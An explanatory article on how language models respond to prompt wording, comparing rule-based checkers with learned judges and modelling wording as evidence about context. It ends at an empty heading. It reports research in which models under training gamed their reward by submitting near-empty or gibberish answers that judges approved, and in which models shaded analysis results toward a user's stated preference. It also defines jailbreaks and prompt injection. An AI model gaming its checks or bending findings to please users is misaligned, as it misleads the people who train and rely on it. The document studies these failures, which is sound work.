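# Language models' sensitivity to wording and its relation to adversarial attacks

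## What it means for a system to be sensitive to wording

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a piece of text called the prompt. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can produce different replies, and researchers call this sensitivity to wording, or prompt sensitivity. It lets a model suit its reply to the reader and the task. It also helps attackers, who can try one phrasing after another until the model does what its developer trained it not to do. A program that checks tax forms by fixed rules has neither the benefit nor the problem, because it inspects only the fields its rules name.

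Take a harmless request in four versions:

- Plain: "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?"
- Polite: "Could you please tell me how long to boil an egg if I'd like the yolk soft? Many thanks."
- Technical: "What immersion time in water at 100 °C gives a firm albumen and a liquid yolk in a 60 g hen's egg?"
- Misspelt: "how lnog do i boil a egg for soft yoke"

A good reader, like a cook, would give about the same cooking time in response to all four versions, but would vary the vocabulary and detail of the reply. The thanks have no bearing on the egg. The typing errors don't either, though they may hint that the writer is in a hurry and would like a short reply. The technical version is harder to judge because it specifies the weight of the egg and the temperature of the water, which the plain version leaves open, and its vocabulary suggests that the writer wants a precise figure.

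### How a model comes to respond to wording

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next word from the words before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. No one writes a rule that "please" should not change the answer to a question about boiling times. Any word in a prompt can shift the probabilities of the words that follow, and the model has to learn from examples which shifts to make.

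A second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on selected examples, such as instructions with good answers, and reward outputs that human raters prefer. They use the same methods to teach it to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons. Because the model learns refusals from examples too, they can depend on phrasing just as its answers do.

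It is less certain how far the first stage of training explains the behaviour of the finished model. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that next-word prediction affects everything a model does, including its sensitivity to wording. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in a simple letter-substitution cipher, it got 21% right if the sentence was probable English and 11% if it was improbable, although the cipher works the same way on any string of letters. But the paper left post-training out of its analysis, on the conjecture that the much longer first stage matters more. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. The conjecture may still hold for current systems, but the 2023 results cannot settle whether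 it does.

### Surface form, register and paraphrase

The surface form of a text is its words, spelling, order and layout, as distinct from its meaning. A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, so changing the surface form changes the tokens even when a human reader would hardly notice. For example, a typing error can split a familiar word into rare fragments.

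Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as legal, clinical, casual or poetic language. It depends on the subject, the relationship between the people involved and the medium they use. Registers have no sharp boundaries, and a writer can change register while making the same request. But register correlates with setting and readership in a model's training text, so the model can learn to respond to it.

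A paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of the original, but checking whether it does is not simple. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in five ways: as a paraphrase, in another register (such as legal, academic or casual), with unrelated background added, with hedging words, and with typing errors and irregular spacing. They measured how far each rewrite was from the original using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The versions with typing errors were furthest from the originals, at about 0.36 on average, and the hedged versions were closest, at about 0.07. Yet a hedge such as "roughly" loosens the request, while a typing error normally leaves it unchanged, so these distances are a poor guide to whether a request has changed. Xie and colleagues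 describe all five kinds of rewrite as semantically equivalent, which seems doubtful for the hedged versions.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a catalogue of 68 small edits for testing models. Tran had a language model judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. The judge found the same meaning in every pair where the edit changed only layout, padding or conventions such as date formats, but in only 74% of pairs with word-level edits, which include typing errors and synonyms. Across all the edits that were supposed to preserve meaning, the average was 67%, compared with 15% for a control group of edits that deliberately changed the content. Some of the shortfall has other causes. The judge tended to count an emotional appeal or a persona at the start of a prompt as a new message, and a few edits applied to data formats that barely occurred in the sample. Even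 so, a researcher who assumes that a paraphrase keeps its meaning will sometimes mistake a model's response to a real change in meaning for sensitivity to wording alone.

### Invariance depends on the task

The idea of "no change" has a simple formal statement. Let *f* be the system, *x* an input and *T* a transformation of the input, such as adding "please" or swapping two letters. The system is invariant to *T* if

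*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for the inputs in question, and it is sensitive to *T* if the two sides differ. In practice *f* cannot stand for the exact text of the reply, because most language models choose their words partly at random and may vary them even when the prompt stays the same. Researchers compare something narrower, such as the option a model picks in a multiple-choice test, the number it reports, or whether it refuses.

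Whether invariance is desirable depends on the task. A model should give 42 as the sum of 17 and 25 whether the user is rude or polite. But tone is central to a message of condolence, and a model that turned a stiff draft and a tender one into the same letter would have failed. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which changes should make no difference. CheckList, a set of behavioural tests from 2020, took this approach with older language software, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same expectation of invariance to irrelevant material placed alongside a question.

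The tone of a prompt should not affect the answer to a factual question, and the measured effects are mostly small. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked one OpenAI model 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and recorded 80.8% accuracy for very polite prompts and 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference equal to two of the 50 questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models and found that very rude prompts generally did worse, though most of its comparisons were not statistically significant. The two studies do not establish whether politeness helps or hurts accuracy, if it has a stable effect at all.

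A system should not change its findings because the user states a preferred answer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) compare the case to a calculator, which should return different results for different numbers but is broken if it returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user says they need a 5. They call the property they want selective invariance, meaning that a system ignores what is irrelevant to the task and still responds to the rest. To test for it, they gave fourteen models the same simulated data on hospital prices. One version of the request was to determine whether mergers raise prices, and another stated that the user wanted to show that they do not. Several of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, reported a much smaller price effect when given the second version.

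Allen and Peterson accept that a helpful assistant should use a user's stated aim as context, but only in how it presents results. A model may frame an unwelcome finding charitably, add caveats or suggest further analyses, as long as the finding itself does not change. This is persuasive for data analysis, but it would not apply to a student who wants the best one-sided case for a debate, because there the stated aim is the task.

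### Relevant and irrelevant changes

A change to the input may or may not matter, and the output may or may not change, which gives four cases. This scheme goes back to work on image recognition. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced an "oracle" *o*, a reference judge, such as a human, who gives the right answer for any input. A change is irrelevant if the oracle's answer stays the same, so that *o*(*T*(*x*)) = *o*(*x*), and relevant otherwise.

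| | The output stays the same | The output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant change** | Correct invariance: the misspelt egg question gets the same cooking time as the plain one. | Over-sensitivity: a travel assistant gives a different departure time because the question contains a doubled space. |
| **Relevant change** | Over-invariance: a user asks for a cake recipe without nuts and gets the usual recipe, walnuts included. | Correct sensitivity: a request for a hard yolk gets a longer cooking time. |

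The last case needs a proviso, since the output must also change to the right thing.

Over-invariance has had less attention than over-sensitivity, perhaps because it is harder to notice. The reply is fluent and would have been correct for a slightly different question. Jacobsen and colleagues showed an extreme case in images, where they could replace the visible content of almost any picture without changing the network's probabilities for any of the 1,000 categories.

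Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found a similar effect in text. They gave six models 50 programming problems in which they had changed single key words, for instance turning a maximum into a minimum, so that the original solution no longer worked. They then ran each model's program on the tests for the original problem and took failure as a sign that the model had adapted to the change. Only 54% of the programs failed. The true share that adapted is probably lower, because a broken program also fails the original tests.

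The same study shows how much the interpretation of a result depends on the oracle. In other trials, Ismailov and Asanova deleted words from the problem step by step, and the models still produced the original solution about 85% of the time as long as a descriptive function name remained. The researchers designed the trials on the assumption that these deletions were harmless noise that a model should ignore or ask about, but in the abstract they treat the result as a fault because a model given so little information ought to fail. Both readings are defensible, since a colleague who can reconstruct a garbled request from its title is useful, and so is one who asks what the request was. Until someone decides which behavior is right, the result can't be given a fixed place in the table. A developer also can't simply reduce both errors at once, because reducing one can increase the other, as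 theorists have proved for some settings.

### How a model answers and whether it answers

The effects described so far are on the content, accuracy, tone and length of a model's answer, but wording can also affect whether the model answers at all. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tests whether readable but irrelevant text can steer a model's ordinary answers on benchmarks, and does not cover attempts to get past safety policies. The two studies of politeness measured accuracy on harmless questions, but a model that gets the same sums right for rude and polite users may still refuse a request in one phrasing and grant it in another.

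Both errors also affect which requests a model refuses. A model is over-sensitive to a word if it declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the verb sounds violent. It is over-invariant to content if it gives the same helpful answer to a locksmith's general question and to a request for help breaking into a named person's house.

An adversarial prompt is an input chosen because it makes a model behave in a way its developer or user did not intend. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a user what the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Tran's catalogue rightly marks hidden instructions as outside its meaning-preserving edits, since they add content to the input and the fault lies in whose instructions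 the model follows.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack works, and the two figures can differ greatly. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in ten and the attacker may make twenty independent attempts at each request, the rate is 10% by attempts and about 88% by requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the meaning of the term varies between studies and even within them. They also observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, which other researchers increasingly question. A reply that does not refuse may still be harmless.

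Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out that a single input can count as a case of over-sensitivity or over-invariance, depending on the input it is compared with. This applies to jailbreaks that reword a harmful request. Compared with the plain version of the same request, the reworded one is a case of over-sensitivity, because the model should refuse both but refuses only the plain version. Compared with an innocent text in the same style, it is a case of over-invariance, because the model should answer only the innocent text but answers both. A successful jailbreak is therefore equally compatible with a model that responds too much to style and one that responds too little to what the text asks for.

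These two diagnoses suggest different remedies. Making a model less responsive to style might protect it from adversarial prompts, but the model might also lose the ability to tell a cook's question from a food scientist's. Making it more responsive to content might protect it without losing that ability. Can training remove the sensitivity to wording that adversarial prompts exploit and keep the sensitivity that makes a model useful, or are the two the same?

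## Rule-based checkers and learned judges

A rule-based checker is a program that applies prewritten rules to specified parts of its input. Its verdict does not depend on tone or register because no rule refers to them. But it may reject a correct answer written in a notation that its developers did not foresee. A learned judge is a trained model used to decide whether a text or answer is acceptable. It handles unfamiliar notation better but sometimes approves answers that have no content. Researchers have compared the two most closely in mathematics, where they can usually check independently whether an answer is correct.

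### How a rule-based checker decides

The checker extracts the parts of the input that its rules name, and then applies the rules to them. If *φ* stands for the extraction and *g* for the rules, the verdict on an input *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *g*(*φ*(*x*)).

If a change *T* leaves the extracted parts the same, so that *φ*(*T*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*), the verdict must also stay the same. This follows from how the program works, so it holds even for untested inputs.

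A type checker, for example, examines a computer program before it runs and rejects operations on the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying a date by a name. It ignores the comments that programmers write for each other, so describing a line as safe in a comment does not change the result, however the comment is worded.

A simple keyword filter compares each word of a message with a list of banned words and blocks the message if any word matches, even if the message is courteous. It passes abusive messages that contain no listed word, and it misses a banned word with two letters swapped because the misspelling is not on the list. It also blocks harmless uses of a listed word, a mistake that language models can make too.

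A program that marks mathematics answers usually finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The working can be chatty or formal without affecting the mark.

Such a program can make both of the errors defined earlier. It is over-sensitive if it rejects a correct answer because of the notation, and over-invariant if it gives full marks to a correct answer reached by an invalid argument, because it checks only the answer. Even Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and found some statements that were vacuous and others that were impossible to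 prove.

### Three ways of writing one half

Suppose that the reference answer to a problem is 1/2, and that three students write 1/2, 0.5 and "one half".

| Student's answer | String match | Symbolic check | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 0.5 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| one half | rejects | rejects | usually accepts |

The string match compares characters, so it accepts only an answer written the same way as the reference. The symbolic check converts the answer and the reference into mathematical expressions and tests whether their difference is zero. It accepts 0.5 because 0.5 − 1/2 = 0, but it cannot parse "one half" because it has no rule for English words. A developer could add a rule for that phrase, but would then need others for "a half", "50%" and so on.

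The learned judge is a language model prompted with the question, the reference answer and the student's answer, and instructed to decide whether the two answers agree. It normally recognizes the three expressions as equivalent without a list of equivalent forms, because its training text used them interchangeably. It can also use the question, so it might reasonably reject 1/2 if the question asked for a decimal. The symbolic check would accept 1/2 unless someone had written a rule about the required format.

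Symbolic checks need many small decisions like these, and developers make them differently. For example, a checker accepts 0.333 as equal to 1/3 only if it allows some tolerance, and a badly chosen tolerance lets wrong answers through. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin that found a checker accepting answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce. Xin also gave four configurations of widely used checkers the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

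### What rules miss in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured these errors on answers written by models. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from models of varying strength, and had GPT-4o label each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked a sample of the labels and almost always agreed with GPT-4o.

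The study reports precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On answers from a strong open model, three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher. Average recall was 92% and 93% for the two that parse formulas. It was 86%, the same as the paper's headline figure, for the crudest checker, which mostly compares strings. On a dataset of general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

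The rejected answers include 45° where the reference was π/4. These are equal only if π/4 is an angle in radians, so a checker that doesn't take the question as input cannot determine whether to convert one into the other. Huang and colleagues also found that recall fell as the answering model got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write down. The same rules may therefore miss more correct answers from the next generation of models.

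Learned judges recover some of these losses. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems with answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with math-verify, a common rule-based checker, and people who labelled the cases sided with o3 in 94% of them. The sample excludes cases in which both gave the same wrong verdict, so it measures only their relative accuracy. A learned judge can also do worse than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report a finding by Cai and colleagues that, on one standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a learned judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

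A hybrid verifier applies rules to every answer, and a learned judge then checks only the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues added a small language model to a rule-based checker in this way, average recall rose from 93% to 96% and precision fell from 99.5% to 98%.

These changes are small, but the hybrid has a weakness that the averages do not show. It accepts an answer if either the rules or the judge accepts it. This improves recall, because the hybrid rejects a correct answer only when both parts reject it. But it also means that the rules cannot block the judge's false positives, the wrong answers it approves.

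### When the checker supplies the reward

A checker's job is harder when it supplies the reward in training than when it marks a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard method for teaching models to reason, a model attempts each problem several times, a checker marks each attempt as 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the model happens to produce a wrong answer that the checker approves, training reinforces it as it would a correct one. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

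Huang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several sources of reward. When rewarded by rules alone, the model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with no special training for the task raised the average to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same judge on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its recall improved from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. These gains did not stop the model from exploiting the judge during training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's separate marking showed that the answers were getting worse. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, and the judge approved both. The best score in this run was 55.6%, hardly better than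 with rules alone. On science questions, training with the same judge lowered the model's score from 36.4% to 35.9%. Rules alone had raised it to 41.4%, and a hybrid with a different fine-tuned judge had raised it to 45.0%.

xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, held up much better. When it supplied the reward, its marks stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives misleading text something to steer, and that a judge trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers learns to disregard surface features. Both explanations are plausible, but xVerify also had different training data from the judges that failed, so the experiment cannot separate them.

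The overall error rate poorly predicts this sort of failure. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the researchers reversed the rewards on a randomly chosen 40% of questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Egashira and colleagues instead used a checker that wrongly rewarded any answer containing one particular word, and accuracy on their arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the reason for the contrast is fairly clear. A model can easily learn to include a word that is always rewarded, but it cannot learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

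Rule-based checkers can have exploitable gaps too. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Helff and colleagues on logic puzzles in which a model had to find a general rule for sorting examples. The checker read only the predicted labels, and after training, some models just listed the labels, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The checker applied its rules correctly, but its developers had not included a test for whether the model had found a general rule.

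### Near-empty answers that win approval

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the weakness of learned judges when a training run collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. They were typically stock phrases that introduced a solution but didn't give one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving them.

To find out how common this was, the researchers wrote ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and opening phrases like those that had appeared in training. They gave each one to a range of judges as the answer to every question in five test sets covering mathematics and general reasoning. The judges also received the reference answer. None of the ten answers any question, so every approval is a false positive. The table compares these results with the judges' accuracy on a public benchmark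 of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty answers approved, average | Highest rate for one answer on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Gupta and Joshi repeat several of these averages in their survey, but the underlying rates vary widely by type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 0.7% of near-empty answers to a mixed set of factual and commonsense questions and 28.2% of those to competition mathematics. GPT-4o approved a smaller share on competition mathematics (3.6%) than on school arithmetic (21.5%).

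A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers gives almost no indication of whether it will approve blank ones. Llama-3-70B judged 92.5% of ordinary answers correctly but approved four out of five blank ones. Math-verify was right only 67% of the time on the same benchmark, so a developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose Llama-3-70B.

A larger judge is not necessarily safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model approved the fewest near-empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with human ones. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well with humans and had low false-positive rates, but the rates rose at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the average false-positive rate of the 72-billion-parameter model from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model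 from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more. For Qwen2.5-72B, the false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero, though on general reasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. If the prompt includes the question, a capable judge may solve it, find that its own solution matches the reference, and approve without giving much weight to the student's answer. This would also fit the higher false-positive rates in the largest models, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

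Huang and colleagues tried similar tricks on the same Qwen2.5-72B, but near-empty symbols succeeded in only 0.4% of cases. Their usual prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, which may explain much of the gap from the earlier result. If so, how often a judge approves an empty answer depends heavily on the wording of its instructions.

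Training can remove most of the weakness, at least for these answers. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model responses, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples of marked answers. The original Qwen2.5-7B approved 12.6% of the near-empty answers, none of which appeared in the training data. An earlier version trained on the ordinary examples alone approved 1.1%, and a version trained on the combined set approved 0.1%, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The version trained on the combined set also agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues did not use this new judge as a source of reward, where a model under training would have had thousands of chances to find other bad answers that the judge would approve.

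Most of these judges are old. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) tested newer ones on 2,458 decisions about whether a research report or a coding session met a stated requirement. It used balanced accuracy, which weights met and unmet requirements equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding sessions, close to the average for human annotators. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.7% and 85.0%, respectively. But these results are for ordinary outputs, and Llama-3-70B also had high accuracy on ordinary answers, so the scores don't show whether newer judges still approve near-empty answers.

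### Who decides which differences count

The developers of a rule-based checker decide in advance which differences between inputs count, so anyone who reads the rules can work out that a polite message and a rude one will get the same verdict, or that "one half" will fail. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, scored their security tests with rules rather than a learned judge, partly because other researchers can rerun and audit rules. They also wanted to avoid a judge that could be influenced by hostile text in the material and whose verdict might vary with the prompt template. Developers can also use rules to limit what a model may do, however someone words the request.

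Training data determines which differences between inputs affect a learned judge's verdict. Nobody has written these differences down, so testers can discover them only by trying inputs and comparing the verdicts.

In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), human experts marked about 4,000 science and mathematics answers according to written rules. They were to ignore capital letters, spelling and punctuation, treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and fail a response that derives the right result but then states a wrong one. A programmer could turn many of these rules into code, but the code would miss any variant the rules left out. A judge trained on the experts' verdicts would have to infer the rules from examples alone. It might well accept a correct variant that nobody had thought of. But if every wrong answer in the examples were a serious attempt at the problem,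 the judge would have no example of how to mark a response containing only a blank space.

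## Wording as evidence about context

The words "leave the mixture to" could come from a recipe or a laboratory protocol. In a recipe the next word is probably "cool" or "rest", while in a protocol it might be "equilibrate". A language model can distinguish the two only by the surrounding words, such as "a knob of butter" or "50 mL of buffer". A model that ignored those words would have to divide its probability between both sets of continuations, and would predict both kinds of text less well. Training reduces such errors, so the model learns to respond to register.

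A language model learns to respond to signs of who is writing because they help it predict the text that follows. On a medical forum, a cardiologist and a frightened patient who ask about the same chest pain symptoms tend to get different kinds of answers. Few writers state their profession or mood, but their vocabulary, spelling and tone correlate with both, and so with the answers they get.

### A weighted average over contexts

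A standard formula from probability theory describes this kind of prediction:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = sum over *c* of *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)

Here *x* is the text of the prompt, *y* is a possible reply and *c* is the kind of context, such as an exchange between experts. The term *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of that context given the prompt, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability of the reply given the prompt and the context. The probability of the reply given the prompt alone, *p*(*y* | *x*), is therefore an average over all the contexts the prompt might belong to, weighted by the probability of each.

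Suppose that medical questions come from only two contexts, expert and non-expert, and that the expert context has a probability of 0.3 before the model takes the wording into account. A technical answer has a probability of 0.9 in the expert context and 0.2 in the other. Its overall probability is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Now suppose that the question contains jargon that experts are eight times as likely to use as other people. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the odds of an expert context by eight, from about 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) to about 3.43. Those odds correspond to a probability of about 0.77, and the probability of a technical answer rises to

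0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.2 ≈ 0.74.

The sum is the same if the writer is a student who picked up the jargon from a hospital drama, because the formula depends only on the text. Imitators change the result only if there are many of them in the training text, from which the model learns how much more likely experts are than non-experts to use the jargon. If experts were only twice as likely to use it, the probability of a technical answer would rise to 0.52 instead of 0.74. For most language models, the prompt is also the only source of information about *c*, although some designs supply that information separately.

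The formula holds for any probability distribution over texts, however a system computes it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a language model contains anything like a list of contexts with a weight on each.

### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model does this by inferring what kind of document it is in. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept that governs which words tend to follow which. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict a document's later sentences, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein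 was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can infer the concept in the same way and continue with "Polish".

The difficulty is that such a prompt does not look like a biography, where a nationality seldom leads straight to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. In the proof, the weight of a rival concept relative to the correct one includes the factor

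exp(*n* × *r*),

where *n* is the number of examples and *r* is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the rival and the correct concept give to each example. If each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural join to the next one obscures, *r* settles at a negative value. The factor then shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the correct concept determines the prediction. Longer examples help because each contains more evidence.

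To test the idea, the researchers trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, and also when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. The networks therefore needed training documents that differed in some consistent way. They also failed on prompts generated from concepts that were absent from training, so they seem to have selected among familiar concepts without being able to form new ones. Even in this simple setting, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

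The proof assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly, that this text has a particular simple statistical structure, and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the training text. Nobody has shown that a large model trained on internet text meets these conditions. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that work on this account rested on synthetic data or pure theory. They also distinguished recognizing a skill from training and learning a new one from the prompt. They described work by Raventós and colleagues in which models trained on a small set of linear functions behaved as if choosing among those functions, while models trained on a larger set could fit new ones. Inference about a familiar context may therefore be only part of in-context learning.

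*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) later tested real language models by having them predict flips of a biased coin from earlier flips. The models updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor starting assumptions. The flips in the prompt also influenced their predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

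Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, came closer to the mixture formula. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and two models of similar size up to 128 example answers in the character of, say, a narcissist, and measured the probability that the next answer would fit the character too. Their equation has two contexts, one for the character and one for everything else:

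log odds of the character = *b* + *γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

The constant *b* is the log odds before any examples, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* and *α* set how much evidence each example adds, with later examples adding less. The probability of an in-character answer therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Another term covers activation steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activations directly. Steering had the same effect as changing the starting odds.

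With four fitted constants, the equation predicted Llama's behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on cases left out of the fitting. It also predicted how many examples make the character the more probable context, which is relevant to attacks that use many examples. But the omitted cases differed from the fitted ones in steering strength, so the correlation does not show that the constants would hold for a new task. The equation also describes average behaviour better than individual replies. Its fit is good evidence that these models behave as though they weigh contexts, but does not show what computation produces the behaviour.

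### Wording tests on GPT-4 and o1

*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, reports two experiments on wording. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In the first, the models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both models did much better when the prompt mentioned the conversion. The experiment used numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, because people rarely convert such temperatures online and the models were less likely to have memorized the results.

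One possible explanation, based on the mixture formula, is that mentioning temperature makes a conversion context more probable, and the right number is a more probable continuation in that context. But the models also improved significantly when the extra sentence only described the task as returning an answer based on an input. The rest of the prompt already made that obvious, so it is hard to see what the sentence could have added about the context.

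In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to multiply two three-digit numbers. It was right 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words and 17% in words that alternated between lowercase and capital letters. Few people write arithmetic problems with alternating capitals, so the drop to 17% might also be an effect of an unfamiliar context. It could equally come from the way the capitals change the tokens.

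In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the other tests from the earlier paper to an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher still ranged from 47% when the correct answer was an improbable sentence to 92% when it was a probable one. It also tended to produce more reasoning when the answer was improbable. But these tests varied the probability of the answer or the task, and the paper didn't repeat the experiments on wording, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model would still benefit from a mention of Celsius.

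### Adapting an answer to the reader

Users benefit when a model draws the right conclusions from how they write. Someone who writes in hesitant English may be better served by short sentences and common words. If a message shows distress, the reply might begin with what to do now and leave the background for later. A user who writes in Spanish normally wants an answer in Spanish without having to ask. Wording can also indicate purpose. A request phrased like a school assignment probably calls for an explanation, and one phrased like a board paper probably calls for a recommendation.

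*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) presents evidence that small models represent a user's expertise internally. Fuentes and Mueller recorded the activations of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on statements by self-described experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and by self-described beginners. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along it. In nearly all of 20 occupations, scores were higher when users claimed a profession relevant to their question than when they claimed an unrelated one.

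Pushing the activations of the two larger models along this direction towards the expert end also raised the reading level of their replies, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The researchers calculated reading level from sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words, so the result shows that the answers became harder to read, but not that experts found them more useful. The users in these tests also stated their experience outright, and a model might respond less, or less accurately, to expertise it has to infer from style.

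*ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that makes this inference from the wording of a query and the user's typing rhythm, then adjusts its reply to match. In one example, the system treats a request for "everything" about a topic as typical of a beginner. That is a reasonable guess, but a specialist preparing a literature review could make the same request. The paper warns that such mistakes could systematically disadvantage some groups, especially people who type or phrase their questions in unusual ways.

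A model's estimate of expertise can affect more than its vocabulary. Fuentes and Mueller gave the same models CVs for an IT job and asked whether to hire each candidate. Gemma-2-2B's answer was yes for about 50% of them. This rose to 75% when the researchers shifted its activations towards the expert end, and fell to 25% when they shifted them the other way. In the question-answering task, stating a high or low income changed the reading level of the replies in all three models, although income does not show what a person knows about a subject.

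### When the substance of the answer changes

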